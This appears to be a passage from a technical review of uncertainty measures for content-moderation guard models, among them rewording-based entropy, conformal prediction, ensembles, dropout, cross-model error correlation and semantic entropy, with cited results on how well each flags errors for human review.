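They begin with an argument for why altering the input should reveal errors at all. Picture each input as a point in space, with $f^*$ as the right answer and $\hat f$ as the model's answer, both expressed as numbers. True rewordings lie along a contour on which $f^*$ is constant. For small random steps of size $\sigma$ along that contour, the variance of the model's answer is approximately

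$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat f]}{\sigma^2} \approx \lVert\nabla \hat f\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

Here $\nabla \hat f$ gives the direction and rate of the fastest change in the model's answer, and $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the one in which the right answer changes fastest. Rewording has no effect when this angle is zero. Otherwise, the model is responding to something irrelevant, and its answer varies with the wording.

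However, the result concerns directions, and an answer can be wrong without any variance. For example, a model whose output is always 0.3 too high still has exactly the right directions everywhere.

### Inv-Entropy

Inv-Entropy is the score that Song and colleagues propose for answers in free text, where there may be no single probability to average. It compares how similar the questions are with how similar the answers are:

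1. The method takes ten versions of a question, including the original, and collects an answer to each.
2. It measures the similarity of every pair of questions and divides each row of the resulting table by its sum, which gives a matrix $P_x$. It does the same for the answers to get $P_y$.
3. It multiplies the two, $M = P_y P_x$. The diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is the probability that the method assigns to question $i$ given answer $i$. The score is $-\sum_i M_{ii}\ln M_{ii}$.
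4. It asks the model each version several times, picks one answer per version at random, calculates the score, and averages over many such draws.

Suppose Inv-Entropy is computed from ten answers, and every pair of different questions has a similarity of 0.5. The score is 2.30 if all the answers are identical and 3.10 if they have nothing in common. If the similarity between questions is 0.9, the score for answers with nothing in common drops to 2.43. If the questions are perfect rewordings, with a similarity of 1, the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are. Inv-Entropy therefore needs questions that differ somewhat in meaning, even though the method starts from the idea of equivalent questions. This may help explain why the bolder alterations gave a higher AUROC than plain rewordings on all three datasets where Song and colleagues compared them.

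Using plain rewordings and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, Inv-Entropy ranked errors with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.79 on five question sets covering trivia, science, general knowledge and arithmetic. It had the best result on all five, but on four of them its lead over the next-best method was at most 0.05, which is within the reported margins of error. On the fifth, the multiple-choice set MMLU, it reached 0.78 against 0.65. A version of Inv-Entropy without repeated answers reached only 0.60 on MMLU, so much of the advantage there seems to come from asking the same question again. The comparison included the model's stated confidence, which reached between 0.48 and 0.70, but not the plain probability of the answer.

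### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single verdict with a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, say 90%. The basic procedure gives each label a score of 1 minus its probability, so a high score means a poor fit. A team calculates the correct label's score for each of $n$ labelled calibration items and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 999 items and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 900th score. The set for a new item contains every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

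If the threshold is 0.6 and the team uses average probabilities, item A gets both labels, because "unsafe" scores 0.45 and "safe" scores 0.55. A set with both labels is an obvious candidate for a person to check. Item B gets only "unsafe", with a score of 0.17, despite the drop to 0.40 in one version, because conformal prediction built on averages does not measure disagreement.

The guaranteed rate is also only an average over all items. If 2% of posts are harmful, a system that always returned "safe" as its only label would be right 98% of the time while missing every harmful post.

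Averaging can still make the sets smaller, and therefore more useful. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, found that mirroring ImageNet photographs changed the size of the set for 75% of them when the guarantee was 99%. They then learned a weight for each alteration and combined the predictions. At the same guarantee, the average set shrank from 37.8 to 31.2 labels out of 1,000. Across their experiments, sets shrank by about 10% on average, and by 14% on images unlike those in training. They attribute the gain to the effect of averaging on unlikely labels. It might lift the right label from 200th place to 100th, so the set needs fewer wrong labels to include it. Moderation with only two labels can't gain in this way.

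Xin and colleagues apply the same approach to language models answering multiple-choice questions with six options. They train a small network to predict the right option from the language model's internal state, average its predictions over six rewordings, and use the average as the conformal score. In their main test, they aimed for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. They set the threshold on original questions and tested it on reworded ones.

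| Method | Right answer in set | Average set size | Labels that change when the question is reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities, one version | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model's own probabilities, average of six | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Small network trained on originals, one version | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Small network trained on rewordings too, one version | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
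| Small network trained on rewordings too, average of six | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The small network accounts for almost all of the reduction in set size, even without any rewording. Averaging over rewordings then makes the sets somewhat more stable, but without the network it made them less stable and lowered coverage below the target. Simply averaging a guard model's probabilities over rewordings may therefore not make its decisions more stable. The network requires labelled examples and, in its main form, access to the model's internal state.

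### Conditions on the guarantee

The ordinary guarantee requires calibration items and new items to be drawn in the same way from the same source. That condition fails if users start phrasing their questions differently after a team sets the threshold. Xin and colleagues prove that their method keeps its guarantee under the extra assumption that rewording an already reworded question produces the same versions, with the same probabilities, as rewording the original.

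A procedure that shortens a question a little each time may preserve its meaning but still violate this assumption, because two rounds produce shorter questions than one. A procedure that turned every question into the same sentence would fully satisfy the assumption without preserving meaning, though the resulting sets would be of little use.

Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure, with its retries and fixed rules, may break the assumption, and they limit how much this can affect coverage. If $\varepsilon$ is the average distance between the two ranges of versions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the number of rewordings, coverage can differ from its ideal level by at most $m\varepsilon$. With six rewordings and a distance of 0.02, coverage could fall from the target of 90% to 78%. This is the worst case, and coverage in the main test was 89.8%.

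### When an alteration changes the right answer

All these methods treat a change in the verdict as a fault in the model, which is fair only if the alteration doesn't change the correct answer. That assumption is safe for retinal images, since a vessel rotated 90 degrees is still a vessel, but less safe for memes, because mirroring the picture also reverses the text of its caption.

Rewording a post is riskier still, since a moderation rule may depend on the exact words. If a language model replaces a slur with a neutral term, the new version may be acceptable, and a guard model that changes its verdict has then judged both versions correctly. Softening "I'll kill him" to "I'm furious with him" removes a possible threat. In item B, the version that scored 0.40 could reflect a fragile verdict or a bad rewording, and the variance is the same in both cases.

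Rewordings that only rarely change a post's correct label can still cause many false alarms. If each of five rewordings independently has a 5% chance of changing the correct label, a perfect model would change its verdict on at least one of them for about 23% of posts. A team that escalated all of these posts would find no model errors.

Song and colleagues accept that altered questions may change in meaning, and Inv-Entropy uses the similarity between questions to reweight them. But two posts can have a high similarity score and still fall on opposite sides of a rule. Shanmugam and colleagues instead learn the weights from labelled examples. Their larger set of alterations included some that do not always preserve the label, and their method consistently gave zero weight to blurring, reduced sharpness and shearing. A moderation team with labelled posts could fit weights to different kinds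 of rewording in the same way.

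## Disagreement among several models

A team can avoid the risk of changing a post's meaning by giving the original post to several models. The correct verdict is the same for every model, so when two models give opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong. The models can be near-copies of a single network or language models from different companies.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times on the same data. Each training run starts from different random weights and goes through the examples in a different order, so the finished networks differ a little. The team runs all of them on each post and averages their probabilities. An ensemble of ten needs about ten times as much storage as one network, and about ten times as much compute to train and run.

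Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, because it switches off different random parts of that network on each pass. Developers already use dropout during training to keep the network from depending on any one part, and they normally turn it off afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, and each post still needs ten or twenty passes.

The entropy formula for altered versions of a post also applies to predictions from several models. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) states it for panels of moderation models. Total entropy is the average entropy of the members' predictions plus the disagreement between members, which is called mutual information.

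| Members' probabilities of "unsafe" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average score is 0.50 whether every member gives 0.50 or half give 0.99 and half give 0.01. In the first case all the members are uncertain, while in the second each is nearly certain but they disagree. The two parts of the formula distinguish these cases, but the average doesn't. If all members give 0.99 to a harmless post, neither part reveals the mistake.

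The usual interpretation treats the members' average entropy as uncertainty that comes from the item, and mutual information as uncertainty that comes from the models. Wawer and Chudziak doubt that this works for moderation, where members may disagree because they weigh free expression and harm differently, because context is missing or because of how a prompt is worded. The formula uses only the members' probabilities, so it can't separate these causes.

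### Toxicity classifiers with a limited reviewer

Kivlichan and colleagues tested both methods in 2021 on BERT, a small language model by today's standards. They compared a single network against ten dropout passes and against an ensemble of ten networks. A simulated moderator who was always right could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

The combined accuracy of model and moderator is hard to improve when toxic comments are rare. The single network already classified 96.3% of the news comments correctly, so reviewing 1% of them could add at most one percentage point. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore preferred a combined AUROC, which measures how well the model and moderator together separate toxic comments from harmless ones. To compute it, they give reviewed comments the correct label at every threshold and keep the model's score for the rest.

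They also measured how well uncertainty predicts the model's errors, using the area under a precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong, averaged over review lists of increasing length.

| Method | Finding errors, Wikipedia | Finding errors, news sites | Separating toxic from harmless, news sites (model alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.780 |
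| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.402 | 0.371 | 0.781 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.405 | 0.348 | 0.785 |

Using ten times the computation improved the results very little. Reviewing the most uncertain comments first, instead of the most toxic, helped much more, raising review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. Reviewing the most toxic comments first became just as efficient when the moderator could review a larger share, because false alarms outnumbered missed toxic comments, but its combined AUROC stayed lower.

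These results say little about disagreement itself, because the uncertainty score was $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability. This score mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. With $M$ members, where member $m$ gives probability $p_m$:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m) + \mathrm{Var}(p_m)$$

If p is the average prediction of ten models, the uncertainty score p(1 − p) is 0.25 both when all ten predict 0.50 and when five predict 0.99 and five predict 0.01. The variance between the models' predictions distinguishes these cases, because it is zero in the first and high in the second. In the study, averaging several networks hardly improved the review list, but this result does not establish whether the variance alone would have found errors that a single pass missed.

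### A hybrid score for ambiguous posts

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, argued that model uncertainty scores alone are poorly suited to toxicity detection. Most of the scores they tested measure how far a network's internal representation of a post lies from those of the training examples, rather than disagreement among models. An ambiguous post can lie very close to the training examples even though the network is likely to misclassify it.

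The results varied a lot between datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a version of AURC in which lower is better. It adds up the risk instead of averaging it, so the numbers are comparable only within one dataset. On tweets selected because annotators disagreed about them, one distance score had an AURC of 1,066, compared with 887 for plain confidence. On ParaDetox, another toxicity dataset, the AURC was 9 for the same distance score and 27 for confidence. The claim that model uncertainty does poorly on toxicity therefore holds for only some toxicity data.

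It also doesn't extend to deep ensembles, which were among the strongest methods throughout. On a dataset of implicit hate speech, only the ensemble clearly beat confidence. This may be because an ensemble's average probability reflects ambiguity in the post as well as disagreement between networks. The ensemble increased computation by 400%.

Their cheaper alternative combines distance with confidence. It works with ranks, because the two scores have different units:

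1. Rank the posts by distance from the training data and, separately, by lack of confidence. A higher rank means more uncertainty.
2. If a post is close to the training data, ignore the distance and use its confidence rank among the other familiar posts.
3. If a familiar post has very low confidence, use its confidence rank among all posts instead, which moves it up the review list.
4. If a post is unfamiliar, use $(1-\alpha)r_d + \alpha r_c$, where $r_d$ is its distance rank, $r_c$ its confidence rank and $\alpha$ a weight between 0 and 1.

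With $\alpha = 0.5$, an unfamiliar post ranked 900th of 1,000 for distance and 300th for lack of confidence scores 600. The weight $\alpha$ and the cut-offs for "familiar" and "very low confidence" are chosen using labelled validation data.

On ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements, the hybrid scored 63.7, compared with 66.2 for distance and 71.0 for confidence. Results varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs, so the hybrid's lead over distance is uncertain. The hybrid added less than 5% to running time, but it helped little or not at all where the test data differed most from the training data. This is a drawback on a platform where slang and topics keep changing.

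### Dropout on medical notes and difficult sentences

Later results for dropout are just as uneven. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) used a scale on which 0 matches random selection and 1 is perfect. For predicting deaths from hospital notes, the variance across dropout passes scored 0.49 and single-pass confidence scored 0.38. For assigning diagnostic codes to hospital records, every dropout score was below zero, while confidence scored 0.25. For diagnoses from outpatient visits, the variance scored 0.28, compared with 0.40 for confidence and 0.44 for the average of the same dropout passes.

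In *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (March 2026), Khallaf and Sharoff compared such scores on a task with a similarly blurry boundary, sorting sentences into simple and complex. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on five languages and tested it on text from other sources, some in languages missing from the training set. On text like the training data, single-pass confidence was hard to beat. Leaving out the 10% least certain sentences raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.81 to 0.85.

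Every uncertainty score was less useful on text from new sources. Confidence lost much of its reliability, while averages over 20 dropout passes lost less. The variance and mutual information from the same passes were less stable than the averages. The 20 passes took about 21 seconds per test set, compared with 1.6 seconds for confidence. Sentence difficulty is only a proxy for moderation, but the result suggests that a team running dropout on unfamiliar posts should try the average before relying on the variance or mutual information.

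### Language models that share mistakes

Disagreement can expose an error only if some other model gets the item right. Suppose one guard model misses 10% of harmful posts and another misses 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' miss rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same 0.5% of harmful posts, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's misses. If the correlation is 0.25, both miss the same 2.1%, and disagreement exposes only 57%.

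Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open language models on five datasets and found an average correlation of 0.25 between pairs of models judging whether statements were true. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, although that share also depends on how many false statements a test contains.

Other studies find that models' errors overlap strongly on very different tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure for legal questions was 87%, and a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average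 correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

The figures for matching wrong options don't transfer directly to moderation. When the only options are "flag" and "do not flag", two models that are both wrong about a post always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same post. Still, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors. Replacing a panel's members with better models should reduce the number of mistakes, but disagreement may then expose a smaller share of those that remain.

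Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge the same statements. Using models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A platform choosing a second guard model would do better to count the posts that both models miss in its own labelled data than to look for one from a different company.

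### How much a panel's disagreement finds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, $\bar\phi$, into a number of independent votes:

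$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

A panel of $k = 9$ models with an average correlation of 0.39 is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that to at most 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

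Disagreement did predict error in this test. The majority was wrong on 37% of the items where the panel split and on 9% of those where it was unanimous. But the panel split on 681 of the 1,000 items. By these figures, reviewing all 681 would catch about 90% of the majority's errors, whereas reviewing the same number at random would catch 68%. It would miss about 29 errors, on which all nine votes agreed. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel would probably split less often on ordinary posts.

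A moderation panel therefore needs some human checks on its unanimous verdicts. Checking a random sample would give an estimate of how many are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no labels, in which models are asked about a statement and its opposite separately. A moderation team could ask whether a post breaks a rule and, in another prompt, whether it complies with that rule. If two models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But the check misses the error if both models consistently judge a threat to be within the rules. In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, but they also both accept the true one in only 6 of those, so the check misses the other 4 shared errors.

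Confidence can still help find errors that two models share, which disagreement cannot reveal. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the statements that both models accepted by the confidence of the less certain probe. This ranking identified shared errors with an AUROC of up to 0.77 on familiar data. A detector trained on labelled errors reached 0.82, but performance dropped to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets.

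### Equally accurate models with different verdicts

Models can also disagree by chance. Models with about the same overall accuracy can classify particular items differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published model. For 34.2% of the texts, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed.

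That figure grows with the number of models, because a text counts as a disagreement if even one model's output differs from the rest. Any given pair of models disagreed on 8.3% of texts. The datasets were deliberately hard, so both figures may be higher than they would be on ordinary traffic.

Even so, disagreement between models missed many of the errors. On DynaHate, a dataset built with people and models in the loop to challenge classifiers, the published model was right on only 58% of texts, but pairs of retrained versions disagreed on just 8.4%. If the retrained versions were wrong about as often as the published one, comparing two of them would expose only about a tenth of either one's errors. Retraining a model with a new seed is evidently a weak way to find its errors, at least on text designed to cause them.

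Gomez and colleagues found that models disagreed more on texts that had divided human annotators, though the models sometimes disagreed where the annotators were unanimous. Disagreement also varied with the target of the text, with conflicting verdicts on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of those aimed at women or men. For a panel of moderation models, this is a reason to escalate splits even when splits are a poor way to find errors, because otherwise the choice of model decides whether the post stays up. Escalating splits would also send posts about some groups to reviewers more often.

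Wawer and Chudziak tested whether disagreement within a panel predicts disagreement among human annotators. They gave one language model five roles, such as protecting users from harm or defending free expression, and had it judge 1,000 social media comments in each role. The entropy of the five votes had an AUROC of 0.66 for identifying the quarter of comments that annotators disagreed about most, compared with 0.61 for the model's stated confidence. Adding a measure of similarity among the five written justifications raised the AUROC to 0.72. Comments on which the roles gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts were the most promising candidates for review. The test did not measure whether the verdicts were wrong, and because all five roles used the same model, they share its blind spots.

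An uncertainty measure that better predicts human disagreement can be worse for choosing which comments to send to human review. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, ran a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 news comments, a sample that overrepresented disputed comments. The model's confidence in its toxicity verdict did not help identify the comments that divided human raters (AUROC 0.46). The average entropy of its answers to six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, did better (AUROC 0.75). But when Yadav assigned penalties to wrongful removals, missed toxic comments and human reviews, escalating comments by the model's confidence reduced the total penalty more than escalating them by this entropy.

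## Disagreement among repeated answers from one model

Wawer and Chudziak got five votes from one language model by giving it five roles. A team can also ask the model the same question several times without assigning roles. Language models choose each token partly at random, so the answers can differ even when the post and the model are the same.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

How much the answers differ depends on the sampling temperature $T$. The model divides its logits by $T$, turns them into probabilities and draws the next token. The arithmetic is the same as in temperature scaling, but here it changes what the model writes. A model that answers "unsafe" in 90% of draws at a temperature of 1 does so in 99% at 0.5 and in 75% at 2. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable token, so every answer is the same.

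Answer agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. If four of five answers are "unsafe", agreement is 0.8. The idea comes from self-consistency, a 2022 method that samples several chains of reasoning for a problem and keeps the most common final answer.

Counting matches doesn't work for free text. Asked which rule a post breaks, a model might answer "harassment" the first time and "it bullies someone" the second. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find answers that a model had made up. The procedure has four steps:

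1. Sample several answers to the same question, for example ten at a temperature of 1.
2. Use a second model to compare the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. Give each group $g$ a share $q_g$. The simplest choice, which *HalluScan* (2026) uses, is the fraction of answers in the group. If token probabilities are available, a team can instead add up the probabilities of the group's answers and divide by the total for all sampled answers, as Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out.
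4. Calculate the entropy over groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{g} q_g \log_2 q_g$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, of which six mean harassment, three mean a threat and one means that the post breaks no rule. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits, mostly because of differences in wording that don't change the meaning.

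Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, which would reduce ten answers to about six.

### Five samples of a one-word verdict

If a guard model writes only "safe" or "unsafe", grouping its answers by meaning is trivial. Semantic entropy is then the entropy of the vote, and it ranks posts in the same order as agreement. At a temperature of 1, each verdict's share of the vote estimates its probability, which can be computed exactly from the logits after one pass.

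Five samples give a poor estimate. If the model returns a verdict with probability $p$, all five samples agree with probability $p^5 + (1-p)^5$.

| Probability of the verdict | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | Under 1% |

Five votes can produce only three levels of agreement, so a platform with thousands of posts can sort them into three large groups but can't rank the posts within each group. If one post has a verdict probability of 0.90 and another has 0.99, logit confidence always ranks them correctly, while agreement ranks them correctly 39% of the time, ties them 58% of the time and reverses them 3% of the time.

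The vote share becomes more precise only slowly as samples are added. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$ for $K$ samples, so at $p = 0.90$ it is 0.13 with five samples, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 900. A higher temperature splits the votes more often, which breaks some ties, but the vote share still estimates a quantity that depends only on the margin between the two logits.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) study models that judge whether an answer is correct. They call a sampled yes-or-no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the token probability and leave it out of their main comparison because it creates so many ties.

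### Longer answers

Sampling is more useful when answers are longer, because the probability of a long answer depends heavily on its wording. A model may assign a high total probability to answers that state the same fact, but divide it among many phrasings, each with a tiny probability.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared such scores on question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarisation, using two open models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. Its measure is 0 when a score orders answers randomly and 1 when it orders them perfectly.

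| Length of the answer in characters | Probability of the answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Plain probability works best for the shortest answers, and semantic entropy works best once answers reach sentence length. The rows differ in task as well as length, since the short answers came largely from multiple-choice questions and the long ones from other tasks. But Vashurin and colleagues also attribute sampling's weak results on multiple-choice questions to short answers, because a model with only a few options has little room to vary. Most guard model verdicts are short enough to belong near the top of this table.

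A coarse estimate may still be useful when a service hides its token probabilities. Vashurin and colleagues also tested this case, using only the text that three models returned. Scores based on sampling clearly beat stated confidence on trivia and on questions about a conversation, but stated confidence did better on multiple-choice questions. A team that sees only one-word verdicts should therefore try asking the model for a numerical confidence before paying for repeated answers.

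*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya et al., 2025) tests the assumption behind all these methods, that correct answers resemble a model's other answers more than wrong ones do. Xiao and colleagues used eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries. For each item they drew 30 answers, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and measured how many words each pair of answers shared. On all eight datasets, correct answers were on average more similar to the rest than wrong answers were.

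Xiao and colleagues then used an answer's average similarity to the others as its confidence. On questions about a conversation, this recognised correct answers with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. Part of that gain could be an artefact, because they also marked answers as correct by their word overlap with a reference. A wordy but correct answer could therefore get low confidence and also be marked wrong. The result for database queries is more reliable, because they ran each query and checked what it returned. The AUROC there was 0.76 for similarity and 0.62 for token probability.

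The pattern was weaker on two sets of database queries when the model was fine-tuned for the task. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes wrong answers less varied. If so, disagreement would be less useful for detecting errors in moderation, since many guard models are fine-tuned for that one task.

Questions with more than one good answer cause a different problem, because a model may give two different answers that are both right, and the difference raises semantic entropy as if it were a sign of error. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and trained a small network to predict errors from each score. For the model Qwen3-14B, on the same scale from random to perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.64 on trivia and 0.42 on a set with many ambiguous questions.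 The probability of the most likely sampled answer scored 0.74 and 0.48.

They estimated how ambiguous each question was and trained separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions. This improved semantic entropy's scores to 0.76 on trivia and 0.51 on the ambiguous set.

Their third test used yes-or-no questions, which look more like moderation, and semantic entropy scored only 0.09 on it, against 0.44 for probability. But this is weak evidence about moderation, because the test had only 100 questions and Qwen3-14B got just eight wrong. The test also counted both "yes" and "no" as correct where the evidence conflicted, so disagreement on those questions could never indicate an error. Moderation datasets usually have one reference label even for a contested post, so disagreement there often does coincide with an error.

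### Sampling over chains of reasoning

Sampling a one-word verdict more than once becomes useful when the model reasons first, because the verdict's probability then depends on the particular chain of reasoning the model wrote. Averaging the probability of "unsafe" across several sampled chains estimates the model's overall probability of that verdict.

If 70% of a model's possible chains again conclude "unsafe", five sampled chains might give that verdict probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. Their average is 0.60, the same as the share of "unsafe" verdicts, so counting votes loses almost nothing. Five chains are as noisy as five one-word samples, and all five would reach the same verdict 17% of the time. But unlike with one-word answers, sampling chains gives the team information it doesn't already have, because no single pass contains the 70% being estimated.

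In fine-tuned guard models, however, reasoning chains seldom seem to reach different verdicts. Na drew five chains per item from the 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard model. Two chains for the same item gave different verdicts for 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

Those rates limit how many errors resampling can find. When two chains disagree, each is equally likely to be the wrong one, so a second chain exposes an error in the first on only 1.25% of texts. Na's single-pass guard model was wrong on 15.3% of texts. If the reasoning model errs about as often, adding one chain would expose about 8% of its errors on text, and adding four would expose at most 33%.

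In the text-only study *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) found that resampling changed a reasoning guard model's majority verdict on about 5% of inputs. Na also trained a probe to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning, then applied the probe near the beginning. The probe's confidence was nearly the same at both points, which suggests that the model had largely settled on a verdict before writing out its reasons. Reasoning did not improve accuracy either, as the same small Llama model reached an F1 score of 81.4 whether Na trained it to reason first or to give only the label.

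Chegini and colleagues' traces seem to conflict with this, because the probability of the wrong verdict rose as the reasoning went on. However, their average covers only false alarms. Verdicts could be settled early on most posts and still change during the reasoning on the few that the model gets wrong. Resampling would then be more useful on those posts than the average flip rate implies.

General-purpose models that judge other models' answers offer another test. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, had such models reason about two responses and pick the better one. They took the share of ten verdicts that matched the majority as the confidence, sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and compared it with stated confidence and with a probe trained on labelled verdicts. These are the expected calibration errors for predicting which response people had preferred:

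| Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 19.4% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.6% | 14.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 70B | 12.1% | 22.3% | 4.7% |

Agreement was the best calibrated of the three for Qwen and the worst for the larger Llama model. A team would therefore need to check agreement against labelled cases for its own model before treating seven matching verdicts out of ten as a 70% chance of being right. The table doesn't cover error ranking.

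### The same wrong answer every time

The most serious weakness of repeated sampling is that a model can repeat a mistake. If all the answers are wrong in the same way, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is 0, the same values as when the model consistently answers correctly. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions for which all the answers had the same meaning.

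Farquhar and colleagues make a narrower claim, which this objection does not refute. They aim to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers, and they describe these as only a subset of hallucinations. Many moderation errors are not arbitrary. For example, a guard model that has learned to treat every use of a reclaimed slur as an attack will flag a friendly joke containing the slur every time it is run.

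Ma and colleagues try to rank the unanimous cases with a score called Semantic Energy. They start from the fact that softmax keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same two probabilities as logits of 2 and 0, namely 0.88 and 0.12. Ma and colleagues argue that larger logits indicate material the model saw more of in training, so they use the raw values. For a group $g$ among $n$ sampled answers, the uncertainty is

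$$U_g = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in g}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. Large logits give low uncertainty.

On questions where all of a model's answers had the same meaning, Semantic Energy distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67, across two models and two question sets. Semantic entropy is zero for all such questions, so its AUROC is 0.50 by definition. Ma and colleagues compared Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy, so the result doesn't show that raw logits are needed. The ordinary probability of the answer also varies across these questions and might have predicted errors just as well.

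Staliūnaitė and colleagues' results give some support to that suspicion. With Qwen3-14B, Semantic Energy scored about the same as plain probability on trivia (0.75 against 0.74) but lower on the ambiguous set (0.39 against 0.48). A theoretical reason for caution is that training does not directly fix how large the logits should be, since adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the model's predictions nor its training loss.

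When a guard model gives a one-word verdict and all samples agree on it, Semantic Energy is the negative of the verdict token's logit, so a team could compute it from a single forward pass.

Combining probability with disagreement may not solve the problem either. CoCoA, the best single score on Staliūnaitė and colleagues' ambiguous set (0.54), multiplies the uncertainty of the model's main answer by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. If every sample matches the main answer, the dissimilarity is zero, so the score is zero however unsure the model was.

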